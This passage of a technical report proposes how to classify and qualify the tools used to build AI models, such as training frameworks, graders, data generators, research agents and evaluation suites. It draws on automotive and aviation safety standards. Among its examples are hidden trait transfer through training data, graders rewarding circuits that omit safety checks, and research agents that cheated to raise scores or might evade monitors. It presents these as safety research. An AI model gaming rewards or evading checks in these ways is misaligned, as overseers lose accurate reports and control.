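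The scope of Part 3 includes AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions, whereas the scope of TR 5469 mentions only design and development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3* adds that engineers should use Part 3 together with the existing functional safety standards. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists an appendix in the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which may be the most relevant part for chip teams. ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, gives no specific guidance on tools that use AI.

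In aviation, EASA has taken the clearest position. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. It added that an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This position is close to DO-254's existing approach. It leaves open what full verification means for a hardware description, because there is no earlier formal description to compare it with.

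More detailed rules may follow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. EUROCAE and the engineering association SAE plan to publish ED-324/ARP6983, a joint document on AI in aviation, at the end of 2026.

The FAA has said less about tools that manufacturers use. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) applied only to its own employees and contractors and was due to expire in March 2026. *BWB and AI* (2026), an analysis by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft designed with AI. JDA Solutions expects the FAA to treat AI output as ordinary design data, subject to existing safety requirements. A chip team that uses a language model on an FAA project should therefore plan to justify its checks under objective CD-10, as it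 would for any other unqualified design tool.

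## Classifying the tools that build AI models

A chip team that uses a language model relies indirectly on the tools that built the model. The vendor used software to train the model and test it before release, and may have used other AI systems to produce its training data. An error in any of these tools could lead to faulty hardware descriptions. Standards bodies have begun to write rules for similar tools that build the models used inside cars and aircraft.

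### Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800

The automotive rules are in clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which takes up about five of the document's 172 pages. The clause covers development frameworks separately from other tools. Development frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, are software libraries that carry out the calculations used in training. The other tools support the AI safety life cycle, which runs from safety requirements through data, design and testing to operation. The clause also contains principles for training and evaluating models.

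According to Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, companies can meet these expectations by applying the procedure in ISO 26262 to their AI tool chain. In *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), Ansys says the clause focuses on processes for handling data, and expects later standards such as ISO 22440 to consolidate it.

Ansys also says that the clause covers tools that use AI. ISO offers no specific guidelines for such tools, so the clause probably applies to them only in general terms. A company that uses one AI model to label training data for another is therefore unlikely to find detailed guidance in the clause.

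The document applies to AI inside series-production vehicles. It covers the tools that train a network to recognise lane markings from a car's camera, but not those that train a language model to write chip code. ISO does allow developers of AI outside the vehicle to use it as a reference if their field has no guidance of its own.

Few companies seem to apply it formally yet. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 industry professionals, two thirds of them working in Sweden. Some knew the document, but their companies largely had no formal process for following it. One explanation in the study is that companies hesitate to invest in requirements that are likely to change. ISO has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

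### What aviation asks of training tools

Aviation's main document on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE has worked on it since 2019, and it covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027.

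The first issue will cover only models that learn from examples with known answers and do not change after training, and only up to DAL C. Models that learn from rewards, and any model at DAL A or B, will not be covered until a later issue.

The presentation describes controls on data quality, performance and the development process, but does not mention requirements for training tools. It says the new document leaves the existing standards in place, so applicants may end up assessing training tools under DO-330.

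EASA is more direct in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. It asks applicants to document what credit they seek from the training environment and to qualify the environment accordingly. As in DO-330, credit means relying on a tool in place of some other check. An applicant who tests the finished model thoroughly and seeks no credit from the training environment should therefore have little to qualify.

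### The dispute over training frameworks

Engineers who have applied ISO 26262 to training frameworks disagree about the result. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, describes a carmaker that uses TensorFlow to train an image recognition network. The network goes into the car, so the framework is TI2. If the developers train the network on 500 images and test it on another 500, they may not notice that it works badly. Guo rates this case TD3, which puts the framework at TCL3. With far more images, Guo argues, the developers are much more likely to notice errors, and the framework drops to TCL1.

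Validas also thinks that training tools can often be at TCL1 if robust, independent checks exist. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warns, however, that other means are unlikely to reveal the errors of machine learning tools, so a project could have several complex tools at TCL2 or TCL3.

Guo's argument depends on a very large number of test images. Extra training images may improve the network, but they do not test it. If the network handles 500 test images without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 images a second would produce an error about every six seconds. To rule out more than one error per hour of driving, the developers would need about 324,000 test images without a mistake. The images would also have to be independent, which successive frames of a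 video are not.

A more basic difficulty is that even a correctly trained network makes mistakes. If a network classifies 97% of the pixels in its test images correctly, the developers cannot tell from the test whether it would have reached 98% without a bug in the framework. They have no exact description to compare a trained network with, as they do for a netlist.

Guo could reply that the missing 1% does not matter. If the car is safe with 96% and the network achieves 97%, the developers have no safety reason to care that it might have done better. This argument works well for a network with one narrow task, as long as the test measures everything safety depends on. It is much weaker for a language model that people use for thousands of tasks, because no test covers them all.

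### Five tools in an invented project

Suppose a company wants a language model that writes hardware descriptions for chips such as the brake limiter. It takes an existing general-purpose model (the base model) and trains it further, using five tools:

- a training framework
- another AI model that writes practice tasks with solutions
- a grader that scores the new model's answers, so that training can reward good ones
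- an AI agent that does research on how to improve the training
- an evaluation suite that decides whether the model is good enough to release

The following classification is an original application of ISO 26262's ratings, and no standard requires or endorses it. It treats the trained model as the product, and the failure of concern is a tool error that makes the model write unsafe descriptions without anyone noticing. It assumes that customers do not completely check every description the model writes. On this basis, all five tools are TI2 because each could introduce a fault into the model or fail to detect one, so their tool confidence levels depend on error detection.

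### The training framework

During training, the framework measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a batch of examples. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average error. If a batch does not fit in memory, the framework processes it in pieces and combines the results.

The framework could malfunction by combining the pieces wrongly. Suppose one piece contains 100 tokens and another contains 900. The framework should add up the error over all 1,000 tokens and divide by 1,000. If it instead averaged each piece separately and then averaged the two results, each token in the short piece would count nine times as much as a token in the long one, and the model would learn too little from long, complicated hardware descriptions.

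*Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes an error of this kind in the training code of Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used AI software. Such an error is easy to miss because the program does not crash, the model's average error falls, and the model improves, though less than it should.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed reports about Keras, part of TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour without a crash or an error message. This count does not show how common silent bugs are, because users can report only those they notice.

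The company can detect the averaging error by running the same batch once as a whole and once in pieces, and checking that the results agree apart from rounding. It can also write a small, separate program that recalculates some of the training steps. This works because a single training step, unlike the finished model, has an exact correct result. The averaging error affects nearly every batch with examples of different lengths, so even a few comparisons would expose it. TD1 is therefore reasonable for this malfunction, which gives TCL1.

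Rare errors are harder to catch this way. If a faulty processor corrupts one step in a million, a check of 1,000 steps would have a 0.1% chance of including a corrupted one. The company could argue that thousands of later correct steps will usually undo the damage from a single bad one. Without evidence for that, it would need a check that runs at every step.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a check of the second kind, TrainCheck, in *Training with Confidence*. It learns rules that hold during normal training, such as which values should stay identical across processors, and reports violations. When they reproduced 20 real silent training errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Because it missed two of the known errors, TrainCheck supports TD2 by itself, but together with the recalculated steps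 it makes a fair case for TD1.

If the company only watches the average error and the model's final test scores, the framework should stay at TD3, and therefore TCL3.

### The model that writes training data

The company has another AI model write 100,000 practice tasks with solutions, then simulates every solution and discards those that fail. This makes the obvious malfunction, a wrong solution, fairly easy to catch.

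A less obvious malfunction is that the data pass on an unwanted trait of the model that wrote them, even though every example is correct. Suppose that model tends to ignore safety limits when a user asks for the smallest possible circuit. The new model might acquire this tendency from the 100,000 tasks even though none of them involves such a request.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it. They also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was harmful.

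Cloud and colleagues explain the effect partly with a mathematical result, which they proved for a single small training step. Both models start from the same weights. Giving the first model a trait shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. When the second model learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the trait. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

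Screening each example is a poor defence here, because no individual example contains anything objectionable. The company could instead use a data generator with a different base model from the new model's. The experiments covered only a few models and traits, so this restriction supports a rating of TD2 but not TD1.

The restriction also addresses only one way training data can do harm. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The company could test the finished model for bad behaviour, but only for the kinds it thinks of. The data generator therefore stays at TD3 and TCL3.

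A model that only labels existing data is easier to check, but the company should not use it to prepare the test data. Suppose it labels hardware descriptions as right or wrong and treats "never more than 120 bar" as "always less than 120 bar". A new model trained on those labels will learn the same mistake. If the labelling model also prepared the test answers, the test will count the new model's wrong answers as correct. A person who labels a few hundred test cases from the requirements would probably notice the mistake. This human check supports TD2 for mistakes that occur often, but not for mistakes about rare kinds of circuit.

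### The grader

The grader is a program that simulates each circuit description the new model writes and gives a reward if the description passes. If it tests the brake limiter at only 120, 121 and 255 bar, a circuit with a disconnected top bit will pass all three tests. If the grader also gives extra marks for small circuits, this faulty circuit will score higher than the correct one because it needs slightly less logic.

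Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Suppose that on a difficult task, one in 1,000 of the model's attempts is right, while one in 100 is wrong but passes the grader. Ten of every 11 rewarded attempts are then wrong, and further training makes the errors that the grader misses more common. An ordinary checker that misses 1% of errors lets them through but does not make them more common.

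A grader does not fit aviation's distinction between design and verification tools, because it only checks answers, yet its errors can enter the product. Under DO-178C's criteria, assessors would assign it TQL-5 if they treated it as an ordinary check, and up to TQL-1 if they recognised that it shapes the model. ISO 26262 avoids this misclassification because both kinds of tool get TI2.

The company can greatly reduce the risk on tasks with exact answers. For the brake limiter, the grader could test all 256 requests. For larger circuits, it could run an equivalence checker against a trusted description. The grader also has to check that both copies of the comparison are present, or a model rewarded for small circuits might learn to leave one out. If the grader checks every property that matters exactly, and a separate program confirms a sample of its verdicts, TD1 and TCL1 are achievable.

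Many properties have no exact test, so the company might use a language model to judge, for example, whether a description is clear enough for engineers to review. That grader might give higher scores to descriptions with long, confident comments, whether or not the comments are true. Training would then make such comments more common, and an engineer who reads 100 descriptions would probably notice the pattern. But the comments might mislead the engineer too. TD2 is a fair rating if reviewers compare each comment with the code, and TD3 if they only skim the results.

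### The AI research agent

The agent proposes changes to the training, runs experiments and recommends which changes to adopt. Some errors it could make are easy to detect. For example, it might try 20 changes that make no real difference and report the one with the highest score. If random variation gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will look almost two points better than average. The company can catch this by repeating the winning experiment several times on fresh test tasks, using a script that the agent cannot change.

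A bad judgement about which safety method to use is harder to detect. Suppose the model sometimes exceeds limits when a requirement is long. The agent could recommend training it on the failed test cases, or redesigning the training data so that limits appear in many different forms. The first method might remove every failure from the test but leave the weakness in place for other requirements. Once the company adopts the method, the error affects every model it trains.

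Somebody has to judge such proposals before the results are in, and this is difficult for AI models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models compare 92 pairs of safety research proposals and choose one from each. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that humans would agree 77% of the time. A model that guessed at random would reach 60% about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the best model can judge proposals at all.

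Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A second AI model is therefore a poor check on the agent's judgement, at least for choices of this kind.

The experts' labels are also opinions, so the test does not show which proposals would have worked. Some disagreements may be over proposals of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice does little harm. But even the human estimate implies disagreement on almost one pair in four, which would not justify high confidence in expert review either.

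The agent is therefore at TCL3 if the company follows its recommendations on safety methods. If the agent only tunes settings, and repeated experiments confirm every gain, TD2 and TCL2 are easier to defend. TD1 would require tests that could reveal any harm from the changes.

### The evaluation suite

The suite gives the finished model 1,000 design tasks, simulates the answers and reports the share that are correct. Suppose it stops any simulation that takes more than a minute and leaves that task out of the calculation. If 100 simulations time out and 882 of the other 900 answers are correct, the suite reports 98%. If the 100 excluded answers are all wrong, the true share is about 88%. The excluded answers probably include the largest and most complex circuits, where mistakes are most likely.

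This error could lead the company to release a faulty model, though it does not introduce the fault. The suite can also shape the model if the company uses it during training to choose between versions. It then acts partly as a grader, and the company may select versions that do well because of the suite's mistakes.

A colleague could catch the missing tasks by comparing the number of tasks sent to the suite with the number it scored. Validas recommends testing the accuracy calculation, including unusual cases such as an empty set of results. The company could also test the suite with answers that contain known faults, crash the simulator or never finish.

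These tests show whether the suite scores its own tasks correctly, but not whether the tasks represent what customers will ask for or whether some also appeared in the training data. Nobody checks the suite's results before release, so TD3 applies and the suite is at TCL3. Validas also assigns TCL3 to tools that verify AI models.

The suite's level depends on how the company uses it. Guo puts a simulator at TI1 if engineers use it only for a quick check before they verify the network on the real hardware. Similarly, if the company ran the suite each night to track progress and used other tests to decide on release, that use could be TI1.

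### Which tools could reach TCL1

The table gives the level each tool could reach with the best check or restriction described above:

| Tool | Possible malfunction | Where the error enters | Best check or restriction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework | Gives short examples too much weight | Changes to the model's weights | Separate recalculation of training steps, and checks at every step | TCL1 |
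| Data generator | Passes on an unwanted trait | Training data | A generator from a different base model | TCL3 |
| Grader with exact checks | Accepts a circuit that ignores the top bit | Rewards | Tests of every input or equivalence checking, and a search for both copies | TCL1 |
| Language model as grader | Prefers long, confident comments | Rewards | Engineers compare comments with code | TCL2 |
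| Research agent | Recommends the worse safety method | Training method | Expert review | TCL3 |
| Evaluation suite | Leaves unfinished tasks out of the score | Decision to release | None after the suite | TCL3 |

The framework and the exact grader can reach TCL1 because correct results are precisely defined and a separate program can calculate them. The data generator and the research agent cannot reach TCL1 because nobody can yet list everything that would make a data set or a safety method bad, let alone test for it. More careful reviewers would catch more of the mistakes people know how to recognise, but not traits that leave no visible sign in the data.

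The evaluation suite is at TCL3 for a different reason: no later check would catch its errors. Much of its work is exact and the company could test it well, so it is the most promising of the TCL3 tools to qualify. Qualifying it would lower the levels of the data generator and the research agent only if the suite also tested for the harm those two could do.

The levels also depend on what customers do with the model. Suppose it only turned tables of inputs and outputs into VHDL, and every customer ran an equivalence checker on every circuit. An error in any of the five tools might then make the model less useful, but it could put wrong logic into a chip only if the equivalence checker also failed. For that risk, all five tools could be at TCL1. A customer who has the model write a hardware description from a page of ordinary text depends much more on how well the vendor controlled its tools.

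## What a qualification regime for AI-building tools would require

A company could classify its AI-building tools correctly and still do nothing about those rated TCL3. In the car and aircraft industries, customers and regulators expect companies to act on such ratings. A regime with the same effect for AI-building tools would need at least eight requirements, each adapted from ISO 26262 or DO-254. The combination is a proposal and does not come from an existing standard.

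### A severity level for the model

ISO 26262 and DO-254 require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. AI models need a similar scale, so that a company training a small model to sort its own email does not have to qualify its tools.

The aviation scale is easier to adapt because a DAL depends on the effect of a failure. An ASIL also depends on how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could avoid harm, which nobody can estimate for a model with thousands of uses. A simple scale for AI might have three levels:

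- **Low:** an error would waste time or money.
- **Medium:** an error could injure people, for example through a faulty chip.
- **High:** an error could harm a very large number of people, or the model will help build or check other models.

Models that build other models belong at the top because their errors can spread to every later model.

The developer of a general-purpose model could earn a lower level by restricting what customers may do with it, much as chip tool vendors classify their tools for an assumed use. The scale could then still distinguish between general-purpose models, even though such models can end up in almost any product. If the developer cannot rule out the dangerous uses, the high level is correct.

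The level should determine how strong the evidence has to be, as the ASIL does. It should not exempt whole categories of tools the way DO-254 exempts verification tools at level C, because an evaluation suite may be the last check before release.

### A written statement of what each tool must do

This requirement copies the tool operational requirements in DO-330. For the evaluation suite described earlier, the statement might require that an unfinished simulation count as a failure. For the training framework, it might require that splitting a batch into pieces not change the result, apart from rounding. Engineers can test whether the tools meet these requirements.

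For a tool with an open-ended task, the statement also has to limit what people may rely on the tool for. Nobody can test whether a research agent "recommends good safety methods", so the company could instead require the agent to report every experiment it ran, and allow engineers to rely on its recommendations only for problems that a named test measures.

This leaves out the quality of the agent's judgement, which may matter most. But the gap is at least recorded, so the company knows that a person has to make the decisions that depend on judgement, and that the agent's opinion does not count as safety evidence.

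Some developers of mathematically verified software already document their work in a similar way. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) recommends that developers state exactly what they verified, against which specification and under which assumptions.

### An inventory of tools and uses

An AI company would need a tool list like the one ISO 26262 calls for, covering data generators, graders and research agents as well as ordinary software. The company should record the base model of each AI tool, because tools with the same base model may share errors.

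The company may be unable to list every tool if agents write hundreds of small scripts a day. The analysis of 37 automotive tools took an average of two days per tool, and at that rate 1,000 scripts would take 2,000 working days. The company could instead list the points where a tool can affect the model, which are the weights, training data, rewards, training method and release decision. It would then classify the agent once for each point the agent can reach and treat the scripts as part of the agent.

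The inventory also needs a stopping point, because each AI tool was built with other tools, which were built with others in turn. Chip teams check their synthesis tool's output or test the tool itself, but they do not classify the compiler that built it. An AI company could stop at the same point, as long as it records the base models.

### Independent checks with justified coverage

This requirement copies the FAA's objective CD-10, but an AI company would also have to explain why its check is unlikely to share the tool's errors.

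AI tools can produce far more than people can read, but for some kinds of output, nobody has to read most of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test's expected outcome into a precise statement about the compiled program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof-checking kernel of the Rocq proof assistant compared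 it with the statement. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

Engineers do not have to trust Claude for this use, because the kernel should reject any proof that contains a mistake. Claude could therefore be rated TCL1 under ISO 26262. Engineers still have to trust the kernel, the statement being proved, and the mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The proofs cover 239 entry points in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, and EconoTimes notes that they do not rule out other bugs. For example, a brake limiter program that passed on every request unchanged would never crash, but it would be dangerous.

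A similar project shows how much reading this approach can save. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. At 100 lines an hour, a person could review the 26,000 lines in about six and a half working weeks, while reading the proof would take more than 30 years.

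The approach works especially well for translation because the original serves as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a program that takes Rocq source code and automatically generates the statement that any correct translation into Lean, another proof language, must satisfy. Equivalence checking works for netlists for the same reason.

A proof may establish very little when there is no original to compare with. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write simple programs through an existing process based on Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be, so the checker had mainly confirmed that they were well formed and would finish. The process did not ask for such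 a statement, so these figures do not measure what Claude could have proved.

Vempaty and colleagues also built their own process, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the accepted programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes.

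Writing the right specification is therefore becoming the main difficulty, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this claim, but the hidden tests support it. For AI-building tools, proofs could cover parts of the training framework and the exact grader. But nobody can yet formally specify that a data set will not give the model a dangerous habit, so a proof kernel cannot check it.

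### Validating a research agent on known problems

If a company cannot check a tool's output well enough, it has to test the tool, as ISO 26262's validation method requires. An experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows what this could look like for an AI research agent. Its purpose was to find out what the agents could do, not to qualify them, but its set-up has many of the same parts as a qualification test.

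The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models. The study covered ten such behaviours, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, then a separate program scored the result.

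For each safety test, the score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combines the fractions closed on three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3 but an ordinary average of 0.5. If a method produces no improvement on even one test, its total is zero.

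The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked all access to one further safety test. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

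The top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to the larger models. In the Petri conversations, the selected methods did better in almost every comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

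A qualification report based on this experiment could state that one version of the agent, with specified software, can find training methods that reduce ten named behaviours in small models. That finding would be useful but limited. Even if the ten behaviours were a random sample of similar ones, ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues also warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the methods may harm unmeasured abilities.

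The experiment also tested the agents and the surrounding checks together. Many proposed methods damaged the model, and the separate program filtered them out. A company could not use the results to justify relying on the agents without those checks.

### Fixed versions and requalification after change

As with chip tools, qualification would apply to one version of an AI tool, including its weights and everything else that affects its output. When a chip tool changes, its vendor may be able to show which functions stayed the same. Nobody can reliably do this for a retrained neural network, so a company would usually have to repeat all the qualification tests.

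Users who run a model on another company's computers also need to know that they are getting the version they tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could show this. The provider commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. This would reveal a substitution, but it would not show that the response is correct.

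A strict rule could make safety worse by keeping companies on an old research agent when a better one is available. The regime can avoid this by letting companies upgrade immediately without carrying over the old version's qualification. They would then check the new agent's work in full until they had repeated the tests.

### Disclosure of known errors

The FAA expects suppliers of ready-made chip design blocks to make information about known errors available to users. Vendors of AI-building tools should do the same, including for errors they have not yet fixed. Their reports would need a different form, because a fault in an AI tool may be a tendency rather than a reproducible bug. For example, a report that a tool "ignores the stated limit in 2% of requirements longer than a page" would be much more informative than one that it "may make mistakes".

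Vendors could object that they have more reports than they can handle and that a public list helps attackers. Recent experience with software bugs supports the first concern. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, but the projects had fixed only 97. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have not yet had the capacity to report many of the bugs they have confirmed.

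Vendors should have to disclose confirmed errors by a deadline, first to affected users and the assessor and then to the public. If they had to publish every suspected error immediately, users would be like the helmet display team, with thousands of warnings and no time to read them. Vendors should also say how many reports they have not reviewed, so that users do not take a short list of confirmed errors to mean that the tool has no others.

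### An assessor with power to refuse

The FAA and EASA can refuse to approve an aircraft, but vendors under ISO 26262 choose their own assessors. The aviation approach is better for AI models at the high level, because a company that picks and pays its assessor can avoid a strict one. A regulator could assign the assessor and collect the fee. The assessor would need access to the company's tools, test records and training logs, which are often secret.

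Outside assessors will know less about the tools than the people who built them, and could approve too much or block harmless work, but they can still find real gaps. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced the formal verification of core parts of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces proofs that other programs ran correctly. In a review on an Ethereum Foundation website, Gunton explained what this work had established and described its known limitations and gaps found later. One review does not show that assessors could do the same for secret training tools, but it is a good argument for giving them the full evidence and not just a summary.

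An assessor who can only approve or refuse will be under pressure to approve. Aviation reviewers face this problem with synthesis tools, which applicants can rarely qualify. An assessor of AI-building tools should therefore also be able to require another check, limit what the resulting model may do, or bar the company from relying on a particular tool.

### Where the comparison with chips may fail

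All eight requirements would be easier to meet if AI-building tools resembled chip tools in four respects.

Engineers can usually specify the correct output of a chip design tool. A netlist, for example, must behave like its hardware description. But even ordinary software has rules that nobody wrote down, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs which break these rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The problem is worse in AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a good score on an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test.

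For such tasks, a written statement can only limit reliance on the tool, and an independent check provides another opinion rather than an answer. Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences correct bad judgements through later experiments, whereas a company might discover such a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model.

Chip engineers can also treat tool errors as accidents, because a synthesis tool's errors do not depend on what the equivalence checker can detect. An AI tool, however, may have learned from the people or programs that check it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the tool does not aim to deceive anyone.

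Tests with planted faults then become less informative, because a reviewer may catch every planted fault and still miss the tool's real errors, which may be quite different. A company should also measure how well its reviewers catch those real errors, and keep some checks out of the tool's training.

Some AI tools also break the rules of their task. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in their study as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A qualification test that assumes mistakes are honest could be much too optimistic about an agent that was trying hard to avoid detection.

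A chip team can look for a checker that shares no code with its synthesis tool. AI companies may find this harder, because different models often share much of their training data, and a company has an incentive to use its own best model for everything. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the agents and the monitor that approved their code. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training methods can make AI systems' errors more correlated than those of human researchers. At least one important check should therefore not depend on a language model, and could instead use a simulator, a proof kernel or a person with enough time.

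Finally, chip tools change just slowly enough for assessors to keep up. One large vendor released new software every six months. AI models change faster, so an assessment that took a year would always describe an obsolete tool. The study of Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in August 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. By the end of September, Tolmach and Klaus were discussing results from Opus 5.5.

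Automated tests are much quicker. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours on each of ten behaviours would cost at most $9,600, plus the cost of the processors that train the models. With enough processors, a company could repeat all the tests for a new version within a few days. People would still have to decide whether the old tests were hard enough for the new model, which is difficult to speed up.

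### What existing rules already require

Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers, including tool suppliers, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. The provider's technical documentation must also describe how it used third-party tools in development. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the date may have changed.

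The Act requires general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to be evaluated with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for these evaluations to be valid and reproducible. This is close to a requirement for the evaluation suite, but neither the Act nor the code, as first published, contains a procedure like ISO 26262's for classifying each tool and qualifying the ones whose errors would go unnoticed.

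California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. Those models can include a research agent. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could greatly speed up AI research. Both mainly address what a capable model might do. Tool qualification also involves checking whether the model's work is correct, because an agent far too weak to reach a danger threshold can still give bad advice about safety methods.

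### Assessing the tools or only the finished model

A regulator could ignore the tools and assess only the finished model. DO-254 provides a good precedent by letting a team use any synthesis tool if the team independently checks the netlist. Tool errors that leave no trace in the model do no harm. Assessors could apply the same tests to every company's models without learning how each company trains them, and companies would be free to change their tools. There are also far fewer finished models than tools.

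But assessing a finished model also depends on a tool, the evaluation suite. If the suite leaves out unfinished tasks, that error may let the model pass. Assessors could use their own suite, but somebody would still have to validate it.

Tests of the finished model can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a fault in the training data makes a model ignore a safety limit in one of every 10,000 requests. A test with 3,000 representative requests would miss the fault about 74% of the time, while a million requests in real use would trigger it about 100 times. Someone who examined the data generator might find the cause and prevent the same fault in later models.

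Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluations combine the two. Carlsmith also doubts that AI assistance could enable ordinary online workers to judge new research in string theory. If people cannot judge a model's output even with help, evidence about how the company built the model matters more. This is a reason to assess the tools as well as the output, but tool assessment is not sufficient, because every tool could work as specified and the company could still have chosen the wrong training goal.

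The regime should therefore begin with tests of the finished model and add requirements for the tools where those tests are weak. At the low level, no tool would need qualification. At the medium level, the company would validate its evaluation suite and keep an inventory of its other tools. At the high level, it would also have to justify its checks on the training framework and graders, and limit the purposes for which it relies on the data generator and research agent. Those last two tools are the hardest to qualify, so until better tests exist, the assessor should not accept their output as safety evidence unless independent evidence confirms it.
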